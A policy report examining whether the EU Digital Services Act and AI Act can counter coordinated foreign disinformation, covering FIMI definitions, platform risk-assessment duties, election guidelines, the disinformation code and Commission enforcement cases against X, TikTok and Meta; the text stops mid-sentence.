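# Whether the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act can effectively counter coordinated foreign disinformation

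## What is coordinated foreign disinformation, and what would it mean to counter it?

Coordinated foreign disinformation is false or misleading material that a foreign state, or people working for one, spreads in an organised way to an audience in another country, usually while hiding its origin. For example, the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), has tracked Russian contractors who publish imitations of the websites of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point* and promote them on X. Two EU laws are relevant to such activity. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, regulates online intermediaries, especially the largest social networks and search engines. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Neither law is mainly about foreign propaganda, and neither contains a general ban on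 lying. How much they can do therefore depends on which parts of an operation they affect and what counts as success.

### Falsehood, conduct and concealment

De Vries, in *Opportunities & challenges in the EU’s fight against disinformation*, quotes the European Commission's definition of disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation lacks this intent. Finabel (2025), a cooperation body of European armies, gives the example of a person who shares a falsehood believing it is true. The same story can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on.

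Both words describe content, so they are an awkward fit for what foreign states do. The EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed using the term in its title instead, FIMI for short. FIMI is a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour has to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and those behind it may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. The content can be true, so a government that uses 5,000 fake accounts to make an accurate news story look popular is engaging in FIMI, while a domestic party that knowingly posts a false statistic under its own name is spreading disinformation but not engaging in FIMI.

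Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a narrower term used in the platforms' own rules, means accounts or pages working together while hiding who runs them. It can be entirely domestic. Some FIMI involves no fake accounts, because the EEAS also counts the openly state-run outlets that feed an operation. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in its 2025 cases, the EEAS classed 9.5% as official or state-controlled and the rest as covert.

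Judging conduct rather than content has practical advantages. A moderator who sees 300 accounts, all opened on one afternoon, posting the same text in six languages can act without knowing whether the text is true, and no official has to rule on political truth. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group in Brussels, noted this shift from content to behaviour, but also pointed out that existing law gives authorities few means to act because most of the behaviour is legal.

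This approach is difficult to apply because intent and foreign direction are both hard to prove. In 2021 the EEAS called proof of intent a key challenge and suggested inferring it from the techniques an actor combines and repeats. Foreign direction is even harder to prove. Of the 540 incidents that the EEAS analysed in 2025, it attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, but included them because they showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks. Such signs may well be enough for an early-warning system, but they would be weak grounds for punishing anybody.

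### One operation, step by step

A foreign government might pay a contractor to persuade German voters, a month before an election, that a leading candidate is hiding a serious illness. The EEAS analyses such operations as a "kill chain", meaning that it divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt each one. A simplified version follows.

The contractor first registers a domain name one letter away from that of a respected newspaper, rents server space, copies the newspaper's design and publishes an invented article about the candidate's medical records. The domain registrar could cancel the name, and the hosting company could take the site down. The newspaper could complain that someone is abusing its brand, and police or a court could intervene if national law treats the copy as fraud or forgery. No social network is involved yet, and hardly anyone has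 seen the article.

Next the contractor has to reach an audience, either by buying fake accounts or by paying for advertisements. The platform can block suspicious registrations, and the state can pursue the suppliers. In a 2025 case that the EEAS cites, European police arrested seven people and broke up a network behind 49 million fake accounts. For advertisements, the advertising network or the platform can check who is paying and refuse the money. If the contractor is under EU sanctions, companies in the EU may be barred from selling it the service.

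The next step is to amplify the material. In one pattern that the EEAS describes, "seeder" accounts publish it and a second set of "amplifier" accounts reshares it. The operators hope the platform's ranking system will treat the reshares as real popularity and show the post to real people. The platform is by far the best placed to act at this stage, because it holds the login data, device data and timing that tie the accounts together. It can delete the accounts, discount their engagement or stop recommending the link. Outsiders mostly see a view count, and almost all of a count of 200,000 may come from the operation's own machines.

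Last, a real person in the EU may pick the story up. For example, a local politician might share it, and a newspaper might then report on "the controversy". The politician may believe every word, and there is no fake account to delete. The platform can still label the post or recommend it less. Journalists, fact-checkers, the candidate and the election authority can answer it, and the state can publish what it knows about the story's origin.

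This sequence is hard for any law to interrupt because the early steps, though comparatively easy to stop lawfully, are hard to notice. By the time the story is easy to notice, much of the speech spreading it comes from citizens with a right to speak.

AI tools can help at every step, by writing the article, translating it, cloning a doctor's voice or supplying faces for the accounts. The EEAS found such tools in 147 of the 540 incidents it examined.

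### The Digital Services Act in outline

The contractor in this example breaks no rule of the DSA. The EEAS notes that the law does not apply to those who sponsor or organise operations, unless they run a regulated online service. It imposes tiered obligations on the companies whose services they exploit.

The lowest tier of the Digital Services Act covers all intermediaries, including internet access providers and domain name services, which have basic duties such as naming a contact point and publishing clear terms of use. Hosting companies must also let people report illegal content. Online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread their users' material to the public, have further duties, such as letting users contest moderation decisions. The top tier consists of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of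 its population (Peers, 2026). They must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (European Commission, *The Digital Services Act*).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does not class web hosting that serves only as infrastructure as an online platform, according to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. The registrar and host of the lookalike newspaper in the example therefore fall into the lower tiers, and the heavy duties begin only when the story reaches a very large platform.

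The Commission designates the very large services and alone enforces their special duties. Each member state's Digital Services Coordinator supervises the smaller services established there. According to SCL's *Digital Services Act starts applying to all online platforms in the EU*, the law has applied to the first 19 very large services since August 2023 and to platforms generally since 17 February 2024.

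The DSA leaves open which content is illegal. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that national law and, exceptionally, other EU law decide this. Most member states do not forbid political falsehood as such, though there are exceptions such as Lithuania, which prohibits disinformation in the media. Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors*, point out that the only propaganda human rights treaties explicitly prohibit is propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. They also cite a European media freedom official's warning that a blanket ban on propaganda would itself violate freedom of expression. The invented article about the candidate might still be illegal, for example as defamation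 or forgery, but being false and foreign is not enough to make it so.

The Digital Services Act addresses disinformation by imposing a duty of care on very large platforms, much as workplace safety law does on employers. An employer has to look for hazards and take sensible steps against them, but an accident does not by itself prove a breach. Under the Act, very large platforms must examine risks that include harm to elections and civic discourse. The Act says they should also consider information "which is not illegal" but adds to those risks, and it lists fake accounts and bots as sources. Countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, with particular regard to freedom of expression, and no provider has a general obligation to monitor what its users post.

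A platform can therefore fulfil its duties and still carry a foreign operation, and the DSA gives the Commission no power to order a lawful post offline because it is untrue. Compliance depends on what counts as a reasonable effort. On this point, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports a common criticism that the DSA lists systemic risks without defining the concept, which keeps it flexible but leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining by the platforms.

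### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. In the example, the company behind the voice-cloning tool is a provider, and the contractor is at least nominally a deployer, although it has a strong incentive to ignore the rules.

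Duties under the AI Act also depend on risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, including certain harmful forms of manipulation. It puts demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote. For chatbots and synthetic media, it mainly requires telling people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other uses carry few obligations or none. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages: the bans from February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, the main disclosure duties from August 2026, and the high-risk rules later.

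The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and treats the most capable of them as posing systemic risk. The DSA also uses that term but measures it by number of users, whereas the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that harms such as large-scale manipulation can come from a wide range of models, not only the most advanced. What is known about influence operations supports their objection. The EEAS judged much of the AI-generated material of 2025 to be low in quality, and such material hardly requires a frontier model. Operators preferred volume, and one Russia-aligned operation put out an estimated 700 or more videos that year.

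### Four tests of success

"Countering" an operation can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether the EU's laws work are often talking about different ones. The simplest is compliance, or whether companies carry out their legal duties. The second is detection and removal, or whether anyone finds the operations and takes them down. The third is reach, or how many real people see the material. The fourth is effect, or whether those people change their beliefs or their votes.

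A platform can pass one test and fail the next. Suppose the contractor runs 1,000 fake accounts on a platform that has assessed its risks properly and has a capable investigations team, which finds and deletes 900 of them. The platform passes on compliance and does respectably on removal. But it deleted the accounts on day ten, and on day three a genuine commentator with two million followers had repeated the story, so the platform fails on reach. Whether it fails on effect is unknown, since the commentator's followers may have disliked the candidate already. Conversely, a negligent platform that writes no risk assessment and deletes nothing would fail the first two tests, but voters would be unharmed if the 1,000 accounts spent a month talking only to one another.

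*Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), by Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that monitors elections, covers 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates around five elections. TikTok removed 78.9% of them, about 580, after the organisation reported them. This is decent evidence of how well TikTok removes reported accounts, but rather poor evidence of how well it detects them, because outsiders found these. It does not establish how many people had watched the videos before TikTok removed the accounts, or that anyone foreign ran them.

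Neither low engagement nor a large number of account removals is enough to show that regulation works. The EEAS concluded that most of the operations it followed in 2025 failed to win meaningful engagement from real users, but those operations may simply have been poorly run. In September 2025 TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active around the election in Moldova, which is outside the EU and where the DSA does not apply. Platforms evidently do some of this work without the DSA, so we cannot attribute deletions inside the EU to the law without some idea of how many accounts platforms would have deleted anyway.

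## What must the largest platforms do about influence operations?

The DSA legally requires very large platforms to do some of the work against fake accounts that they were already doing. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks that their services create, Article 35 to reduce those risks, and Article 37 to pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* (Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken, 2025) points out that the word "disinformation" appears only in the Act's recitals, not in these articles, and that the Act never defines it. What a platform must do about a foreign contractor running 5,000 fake accounts therefore depends on broader wording.

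### Assessing the risk

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022, copy on the website of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights). The platform must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. For example, if it wants to introduce paid livestreams two months before an election, and they could seriously affect the campaign, it must assess that risk before the launch.

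Elections come under Article 34(1)(c), which covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as effects on public security. Because foreseeable effects count, a platform must study how an influence operation could do damage before one does.

Article 34(2) applies most directly to foreign operations. It requires platforms to examine how their recommender systems, content moderation, terms of use, advertising systems and data practices influence each risk. They must also analyse the influence of "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation", as quoted in Prighter's *Article 34*. Inauthentic use would include one person running 40 accounts under invented names, and automated exploitation would include software that likes and reshares posts.

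Under Article 34(2) of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must consider accounts used to manipulate their services, whatever the accounts post and whoever is paying. For example, EFCSN's *Elections, health, scams* (2026), published by a network of European fact-checking organisations, describes 550 TikTok accounts that posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. The operators wanted to qualify for TikTok's payments to creators, but TikTok has to consider such accounts just as it would if a foreign ministry ran them.

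The Act treats manipulation as something that can worsen one of the listed systemic risks, not as a systemic risk in its own right. The platform must assess how fake accounts could affect an election, for example, but a bot network that promotes perfume would not count as an election risk. The assessment must also take regional and linguistic differences into account, so a platform that catches fake accounts well in German but poorly in Latvian should discover the gap. According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the authorities on request.

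The recitals are more explicit about influence operations, but they only help courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty on their own. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that four of them mention disinformation campaigns, coordinated manipulation or fake accounts, but only as examples of what platforms should consider. It attributes the consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk to years of research and discussion among experts rather than to a literal reading of the law. This is a good objection to the idea that Article 34 obliges platforms to hunt for false statements. It applies much less to fake accounts, because the binding text mentions "inauthentic use". The Commission kept close to that text when it opened a case against TikTok over Romania's 2024 election. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the Commission described the risk as "coordinated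 inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service".

### Reducing the risk

Once a platform has identified a risk, Article 35(1) requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures tailored to that risk. The article lists eleven kinds of measure as examples, and the platform largely chooses which to take. It might change the design of its service, for instance by limiting how many posts a new account can publish in an hour. It might also rewrite its terms of use or enforce them better, test its recommender system, alter its advertising system, assign more staff to detection or cooperate with other platforms.

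The last item on the list covers deepfakes, meaning images, audio and video that appreciably resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The platform can mark them prominently and give users an easy way to label them. The item does not cover text, so it would apply to a recording that clones the voice of the candidate's doctor but not to an AI-written article about the same invented illness.

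The DSA does not ban fake accounts. Platforms ban them in their own terms of use, and Article 34(2) builds on this by requiring platforms to assess the rapid spread of material that breaks those terms. Relaxing the terms would not necessarily free a platform from its obligations, because adapting them is itself one of the measures in Article 35, and the Commission could argue that rules which tolerate coordinated fake accounts are an inadequate response to the risk. Platforms must also respect users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken suggest that a label or a fact-check may therefore sometimes be more appropriate than removal.

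Stricter duties apply where national law makes a falsehood illegal. Malta makes it a crime to maliciously spread false news that is likely to alarm the public, and Cyprus has a similar offence. A national authority can then order a platform to act against a post, and any user can report it. Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national coordinator has approved. A platform that leaves illegal material online after a properly submitted notice can lose its protection from liability. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues observe that this may encourage platforms to remove too much.

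### Feeds, advertisements and audits

Other duties in the DSA are more specific. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. This gives users some control but is a weak defence against an influence operation. If the feed shows the newest posts first, a network that posts every two minutes may get more exposure there than in the ordinary feed.

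DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out that the Act also does not require platforms to give candidates balanced reach. It found that when platforms discuss the risks of recommender systems, they mainly cite measures against manipulation such as fake engagement.

Advertising is easier to trace. Under Article 39, the public archive of advertisements must show who the advertiser was, who paid, how each advertisement was targeted and how many people it reached. The contractor in the earlier example could still pay through a front company, but journalists could see the advertisement after the campaign and might find the same company behind others. The archives evidently need work. *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission opened a call for evidence on guidelines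 for them in November 2026. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national coordinators, hopes the guidelines will simplify the archives' structure and make outside review easier.

Under Article 37, platforms must also undergo an audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The recitals describe how it should work (Council of the European Union, 2022). The platform has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions, including about its algorithms. The auditor must not sell the platform certain other services or accept a fee that depends on the outcome, and platforms have to change auditors periodically. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, or explains why it could not reach a conclusion. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has to report how it has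 dealt with them.

An auditor can test an advertising archive by searching for advertisements known to have run. Auditing compliance with Article 35 is much harder, because the Act sets no limit on fake accounts and no deadline for finding them. The auditor can check that a detection team exists, that its tools work as described and that managers read its reports, but must then judge whether all this amounts to a "reasonable" effort. A positive opinion is therefore fairly good evidence that a platform's procedures are orderly, but weaker evidence that influence operations fail.

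### A case of 5,000 fake accounts

The duty to keep an advertising archive is an obligation of result, so a platform without an archive is in breach. The duty of care in Article 35 is mostly an obligation of means, which a platform breaches by not making a proper effort. But the article also requires measures to be "effective". They don't have to be perfect, but a measure that does nothing fails this requirement even if the platform adopted it sincerely.

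Suppose researchers find 5,000 fake accounts on a platform three weeks before a national election, all promoting a story about a candidate's illness. This would prove that someone manipulated the service, but to prove a breach of the DSA, the Commission would also have to show that the platform's risk assessment or precautions were inadequate.

The risk assessment is probably easier to challenge, because most of the evidence is in the platform's own files. For example, its last report may not analyze inauthentic use in that country, or its staff may have tested detection only in English. Either could breach Article 34 even if the 5,000 accounts had never posted anything.

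A case under Article 35 requires more proof. The Commission would have to establish that the threat to the election was serious and probable enough to call for action, that the platform knew or should have known about it, and that the platform took neither an available, reasonable measure nor a comparable one. Useful evidence might be that 3,000 of the accounts were registered on one night from the same block of internet addresses, or that fact-checkers reported the network and waited 19 days for an answer. It would be particularly damaging if the platform already had a tool that detects such networks and had switched it on in France but not in the country holding the election.

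The platform could reply that the Commission is looking only at its failures. The platform may have blocked two million suspicious registrations that year and missed only these 5,000. It could add that the accounts mostly talked to one another and reached hardly any voters. It could also argue, with some force, that stricter detection would do more harm than good. If the platform has 20 million accounts in the country, a system that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine accounts would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 fakes. But it would also flag about 20,000 real people, so more than four in five of the accounts flagged during the election campaign would be genuine.

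The Commission's best answer is that the platform has options short of suspension. It could ask the flagged accounts to confirm a phone number, or stop counting their likes in its recommendations until it has checked them. Neither would silence anyone for long. On such facts, a platform that had ignored warnings would probably lose, but one that had tested its tools, recorded its reasons and answered reports within a day would have a good defence, even if the network had fooled many people.

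### The 2024 election guidelines and their revision

What counts as reasonable is clearer for elections than for other risks, because the Commission has issued guidelines under Article 35(3). In *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), published shortly before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the Commission advises platforms to have their measures running one to six months before an election, depending on the risk, and to keep them in place for at least a month afterwards. Platforms should also consider a dedicated team for each election, with staff who know the local language and politics and can deal with foreign interference. They should rehearse their response to emergencies and involve senior management in it.

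The Commission recommends enforceable rules against impersonating candidates, buying fake engagement, secretly paying influencers and coordinating inauthentic behaviour. Platforms should share what they know about such threats, since a network that one company removes can move to another. They should also measure whether their precautions work, for example with A/B tests, which show a new feature to some users but not others.

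By 2026 several governments wanted stronger guidance. *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the French president had written to the Commission in March to ask for stricter controls on platform algorithms and a stronger role for member states. The European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, also called for a swift revision of the guidance. The Commission published a draft on 10 November 2026, with comments due by 23 November. The national coordinators' board expects the final version before the end of the year.

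The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five main changes, which are compared below with the 2024 recommendations on the same subjects.

| Subject | Guidelines of 2024 | Draft of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Timely detection and disruption where the platform has identified manipulation as a relevant risk | Early detection of coordinated inauthentic behaviour; dismantling of the networks behind it |
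| Recommender systems | Regular assessment; tests by outside experts; less prominence for content that fact-checkers have found false | Checks on suspicious trends before they go viral; manipulation tests before every national election; a record of changes in the six months before a vote |
| AI-generated content | Clear labels on deepfakes, which stay on when users share them; detection of watermarks | Clear labels on deepfakes, which stay on when users share them; fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
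| Candidates | Rules against impersonation; attention to illegal threats and harassment | Dedicated channels to platforms; swift handling of threats, harassment and impersonation; neutral treatment of all candidates |
| Reporting | Internal review after the election, with a public version | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, with a public version |

The Commission presents lasting labels for deepfakes as one of the "new safeguards", but it had already recommended them in 2024. The larger change is that several recommendations now specify a date or a document. It is easier to check whether a platform ran a test before the Dutch election than whether it has "regularly" assessed its recommender system. In the case of the 5,000 accounts, a record of changes to the recommender system would also help investigators establish whether a change to the platform's ranking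 had helped the network.

The advice to assess suspicious trends before they go viral may be the hardest to follow. An unknown candidate whose videos suddenly get a million views may have hired a bot network, or may just be popular. The two can look much alike in the first hours, and a platform that slows the spread while it investigates is interfering in the campaign if its suspicion turns out to be wrong. The European Commission describes the draft as content-neutral and says it does not ask platforms to delete lawful content, which is consistent with the focus on coordinated accounts. The 2024 advice to give less prominence to content that fact-checkers have found false is harder to call neutral, although it does not call for deletion either.

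The guidelines are not binding, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a platform that does not follow them has to prove that its own measures are equally effective. If a platform asks what else it could have done about the 5,000 accounts, the Commission can point to the guidelines. They do not settle a case, though, because the Commission wrote that the appropriate measures depend on the service and the risk. The Commission also offers voluntary reviews of a platform's election measures, but it can still open an investigation later.

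### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

A second benchmark, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, comes largely from the industry. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising associations signed the first version in 2018. It was voluntary, and a stronger version with 44 commitments replaced it in 2022. In February 2025, at the signatories' request, the Commission and the national coordinators' board endorsed the 2022 version as a code of conduct under the DSA, effective 1 July.

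The part of the Code most relevant to foreign operations is a common list of practices that signatories agree not to allow. It includes fake accounts, amplification by bots, impersonation, malicious deepfakes, paid engagement and the release of hacked documents to influence public debate. Signatories also agree to share information about operations that move between services. An operation may prepare its material on one platform, promote it on another and run its advertisements on a third, in which case no single company sees all of it.

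The Code also sets up a rapid response system for elections. A fact-checking organisation that notices a suspicious account, post or trend can alert the platforms through a dedicated channel, separate from the millions of ordinary complaints. The platform reviews the report under its own rules and tells the organisation what it has done, but it does not have to agree with the report. The system can shorten the time between discovery and response, which was 19 days in the example above, but it cannot help with a network that nobody outside the platform has noticed.

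Since July 2025, signatories' adherence to the Code has been subject to an independent annual audit, and the Commission has treated the Code as a benchmark for compliance with Article 35. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, following a code may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk, but signing one does not create a presumption of compliance. If a company refuses the Commission's invitation to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may take this into account when deciding whether the company has broken the law.

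Companies can still leave the EU's disinformation code or sign only some of its commitments. Twitter, now X, left in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reports that Google has since removed a search feature that had displayed fact-checks 120 million times in six months in the EU alone, and that Meta has severely cut its payments to fact-checkers. EFCSN has an interest here, because its members work with both companies and Meta pays them. The cuts are still a loss, mainly late in an operation, when genuine users repeat a story and there are no more fake accounts to delete. They have less effect on a platform's ability to find fake accounts.

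The annual audit may make this problem worse. Before 2025, a company that neglected a commitment it had signed risked little more than bad publicity. Now an auditor may record the failure, so a cautious company has a reason to sign fewer commitments. X remains fully subject to Article 35, but the Commission has to assess its measures without commitments that X has accepted.

The first reports under the new arrangement came out in 2026 and covered July to December 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) lists the main services included, such as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, Google Search, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok. The very large platforms report every six months, with separate sections on elections and the war in Ukraine. Digital Watch notes that the Commission announced the reports without evaluating whether the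 measures in them were sufficient. The reports contain the companies' descriptions of their own work, so they do not by themselves prove compliance.

### What the risk reports contain

Platforms also publish their annual risk assessments under Article 34. TikTok's devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, according to EFF. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil liberties and democracy groups Liberties and EPD, examines how the second round of assessments dealt with the same subject. The two groups want platforms to publish indicators that would let outsiders verify whether the measures work, and they ask the Commission to explain more clearly what method it expects. Without such measurable information, they argue, the system will struggle to protect democratic debate. The Commission has reason to take both groups seriously, since its 2024 guidelines referred platforms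 to their recommendations.

Each year the national coordinators' board and the Commission must publish a report on the most prominent systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. The headline of Agence Europe's article on the first report, *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms*, stated that the Commission considered the platforms' management of those risks generally effective. That is difficult to reconcile with the report's disclaimer, discussed in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), that it does not assess whether platforms comply with their obligations. The same critique finds that the board identified no best or even good practices, although the DSA requires it to, and mostly summarised information that platforms, researchers and civil society had already published.

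The second report, published in 2026, classes foreign interference and information manipulation as a systemic risk to elections and civic discourse, including coordinated inauthentic behaviour on and off the platforms. It also quotes EFCSN's argument that bots and fake personas unfairly limit citizens' freedom of expression by drowning out their speech. This matters when judging whether removing accounts is proportionate, because removal can protect free expression as well as restrict it. EFCSN points out that the second report, like the first, names no best practice and warns that a listed measure may be neither effective nor in use. Three years after the duties began to apply, platforms could not learn from these reports which available defence against fake networks was best.

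Platforms have a reasonable answer to some of this criticism. If they published the exact signals that lead them to suspend an account, contractors running influence operations could use them to avoid detection. For this reason, Article 42 of the DSA lets a platform leave out of its public report anything that would make its service easier to attack, provided that it sends the full report to the authorities. The confidential version of a vague public report may therefore be quite detailed. But platforms could still publish their results. In its 2024 guidelines, the Commission asked them to record how long they take to respond to reports and how many people see harmful content before they act on it. A platform could disclose, for example, that it removed a network after nine days and 400,000 views without revealing how it detected the network.

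## How can the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, and what has it done?

If the Commission considers a platform's risk assessment or precautions inadequate, it can respond with measures ranging from a letter with questions to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. By 5 December 2026 it had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act, totalling €870 million. Two concerned illegal products in online shops and one concerned transparency at X. The Commission has not yet based a final decision on a platform's failure to reduce the risk of foreign interference.

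### From a letter to a court order

The Commission usually starts with a request for information, a list of questions with a deadline. A company may ignore a simple request but must not give a misleading answer, while a request sent as a formal decision requires a reply. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. Meta received six requests between October 2023 and March 2024. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*, which reproduces a Commission press release, Meta's replies on disinformation, generative AI and other subjects helped to justify opening a case.

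A retention order stops a company from deleting evidence. Without one, a platform might routinely delete login records after three months, including those that prove a group of fake accounts belongs together. The Commission's list of its main enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, includes two retention orders, one sent to TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian elections and one sent to X in January 2025. Investigators can also interview people, inspect a company's premises and ask its staff to explain how an algorithm works.

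The Commission can next open formal proceedings if it suspects a breach, based on its own monitoring or reliable sources, according to *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (Lacourt, 2024). Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the Act sets no deadline for completing them.

The Commission can order interim measures if users could suffer serious harm before an investigation ends. It threatened to do so in April 2024, when it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and its promise to withdraw them became legally binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened. This speed would be valuable against an influence operation during an election campaign, which lasts only weeks. But a platform has to find a bot network before it can remove it, so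 such an order would be harder to carry out than suspending the rewards was for TikTok.

Most cases move more slowly, through preliminary findings, in which the Commission explains why it believes the platform is in breach. The company may then examine the file and reply in writing. It may also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes that part of the case without finding a breach. If the company later breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it without having to prove the original breach.

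Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day in this example.

The last resort is a temporary suspension of the service. The Commission cannot order one itself, so it must ask the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base to go to court. For Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. The Commission must first have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A suspension normally lasts four weeks, though the court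 can extend it. An invented story about a candidate's illness would fall far short of these conditions. A campaign that incited attacks on polling stations might meet them once slower remedies had failed.

### The crisis mechanism

Article 36 of the Act provides a separate procedure for emergencies, when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If the board of national coordinators recommends action, the Commission can require very large platforms to examine whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report on the results. The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

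The Commission has almost certainly never used this power. It must publish any such decision, and its list of enforcement actions contains none.

The mechanism would probably suit only a few influence operations. It would suit fake evacuation orders that spread across several border regions during a military attack, but not a smear against one politician. Even in a crisis, the platform chooses which measures to take.

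For less extreme cases, the Commission announced in November 2025 that it was preparing an "incidents and crisis protocol". Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, describes it as a way for authorities to coordinate when large-scale or cross-border manipulation occurs. It could save time if, for example, the Latvian coordinator discovers a network also active in Estonia, but it would not give either authority any new power over the platform.

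### The cases that touch on manipulation

The table below covers the proceedings that concern manipulation or the tools outsiders use to detect it. Dates up to 6 November 2026 come from the Commission's list, and later dates for Meta come from its press releases.

| Platform and subject | Opened | Later steps | Position on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X: measures against information manipulation | 18 December 2023 | No preliminary findings | Open |
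| X: blue checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | 18 December 2023 | Preliminary findings, 12 July 2024; €120 million fine, 5 December 2025; action plan accepted, 15 July 2026 | Breach found; X has appealed |
| X: Grok and recommender systems | 26 January 2026 | No preliminary findings | Open |
| TikTok: advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 15 May 2025 | Closed by commitments, 5 December 2025 |
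| TikTok: election risks | 17 December 2024 | No preliminary findings | Open |
| Meta: deceptive advertising and disinformation | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings on scam advertisements only, 3 December 2026 | Open |
| Meta: political content and election monitoring | 30 April 2024 | No preliminary findings on these subjects | Open |
| Meta: researchers' access to data | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 24 October 2025 | Open |
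| Meta: reporting and complaints | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 24 October 2025 | Closed by commitments, 30 November 2026 |

The Commission has reached final results on the checkmark, the advertising archives, data access at X, and Meta's reporting and complaints systems. All of these can help people notice or report an influence operation, but the Commission did not have to decide in any of these cases whether a platform was doing enough to stop such operations.

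### The case against X

The Commission sent X a first request for information on 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel. On 18 December it opened formal proceedings against X, the first under the Act. CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, a copy of the announcement, lists illegal content and X's measures against information manipulation among the subjects. The Commission particularly wanted to examine Community Notes, which lets users write and rate corrections that X displays under misleading posts. The case also covered the blue checkmark, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

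The Commission would find Community Notes hard to judge even with full access to X's records. Suppose a false story gets two million views in a day, and a note appears after 15 hours, when 1.6 million people have seen it. The Commission would need many such examples, and it would have to decide whether 15 hours is too slow, what X could reasonably have done instead, and whether the answer is the same in Slovak, which has perhaps a few hundred active note writers, as it is in English.

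The transparency breaches were much easier to establish, and the Commission issued preliminary findings on them after seven months. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains the three breaches:

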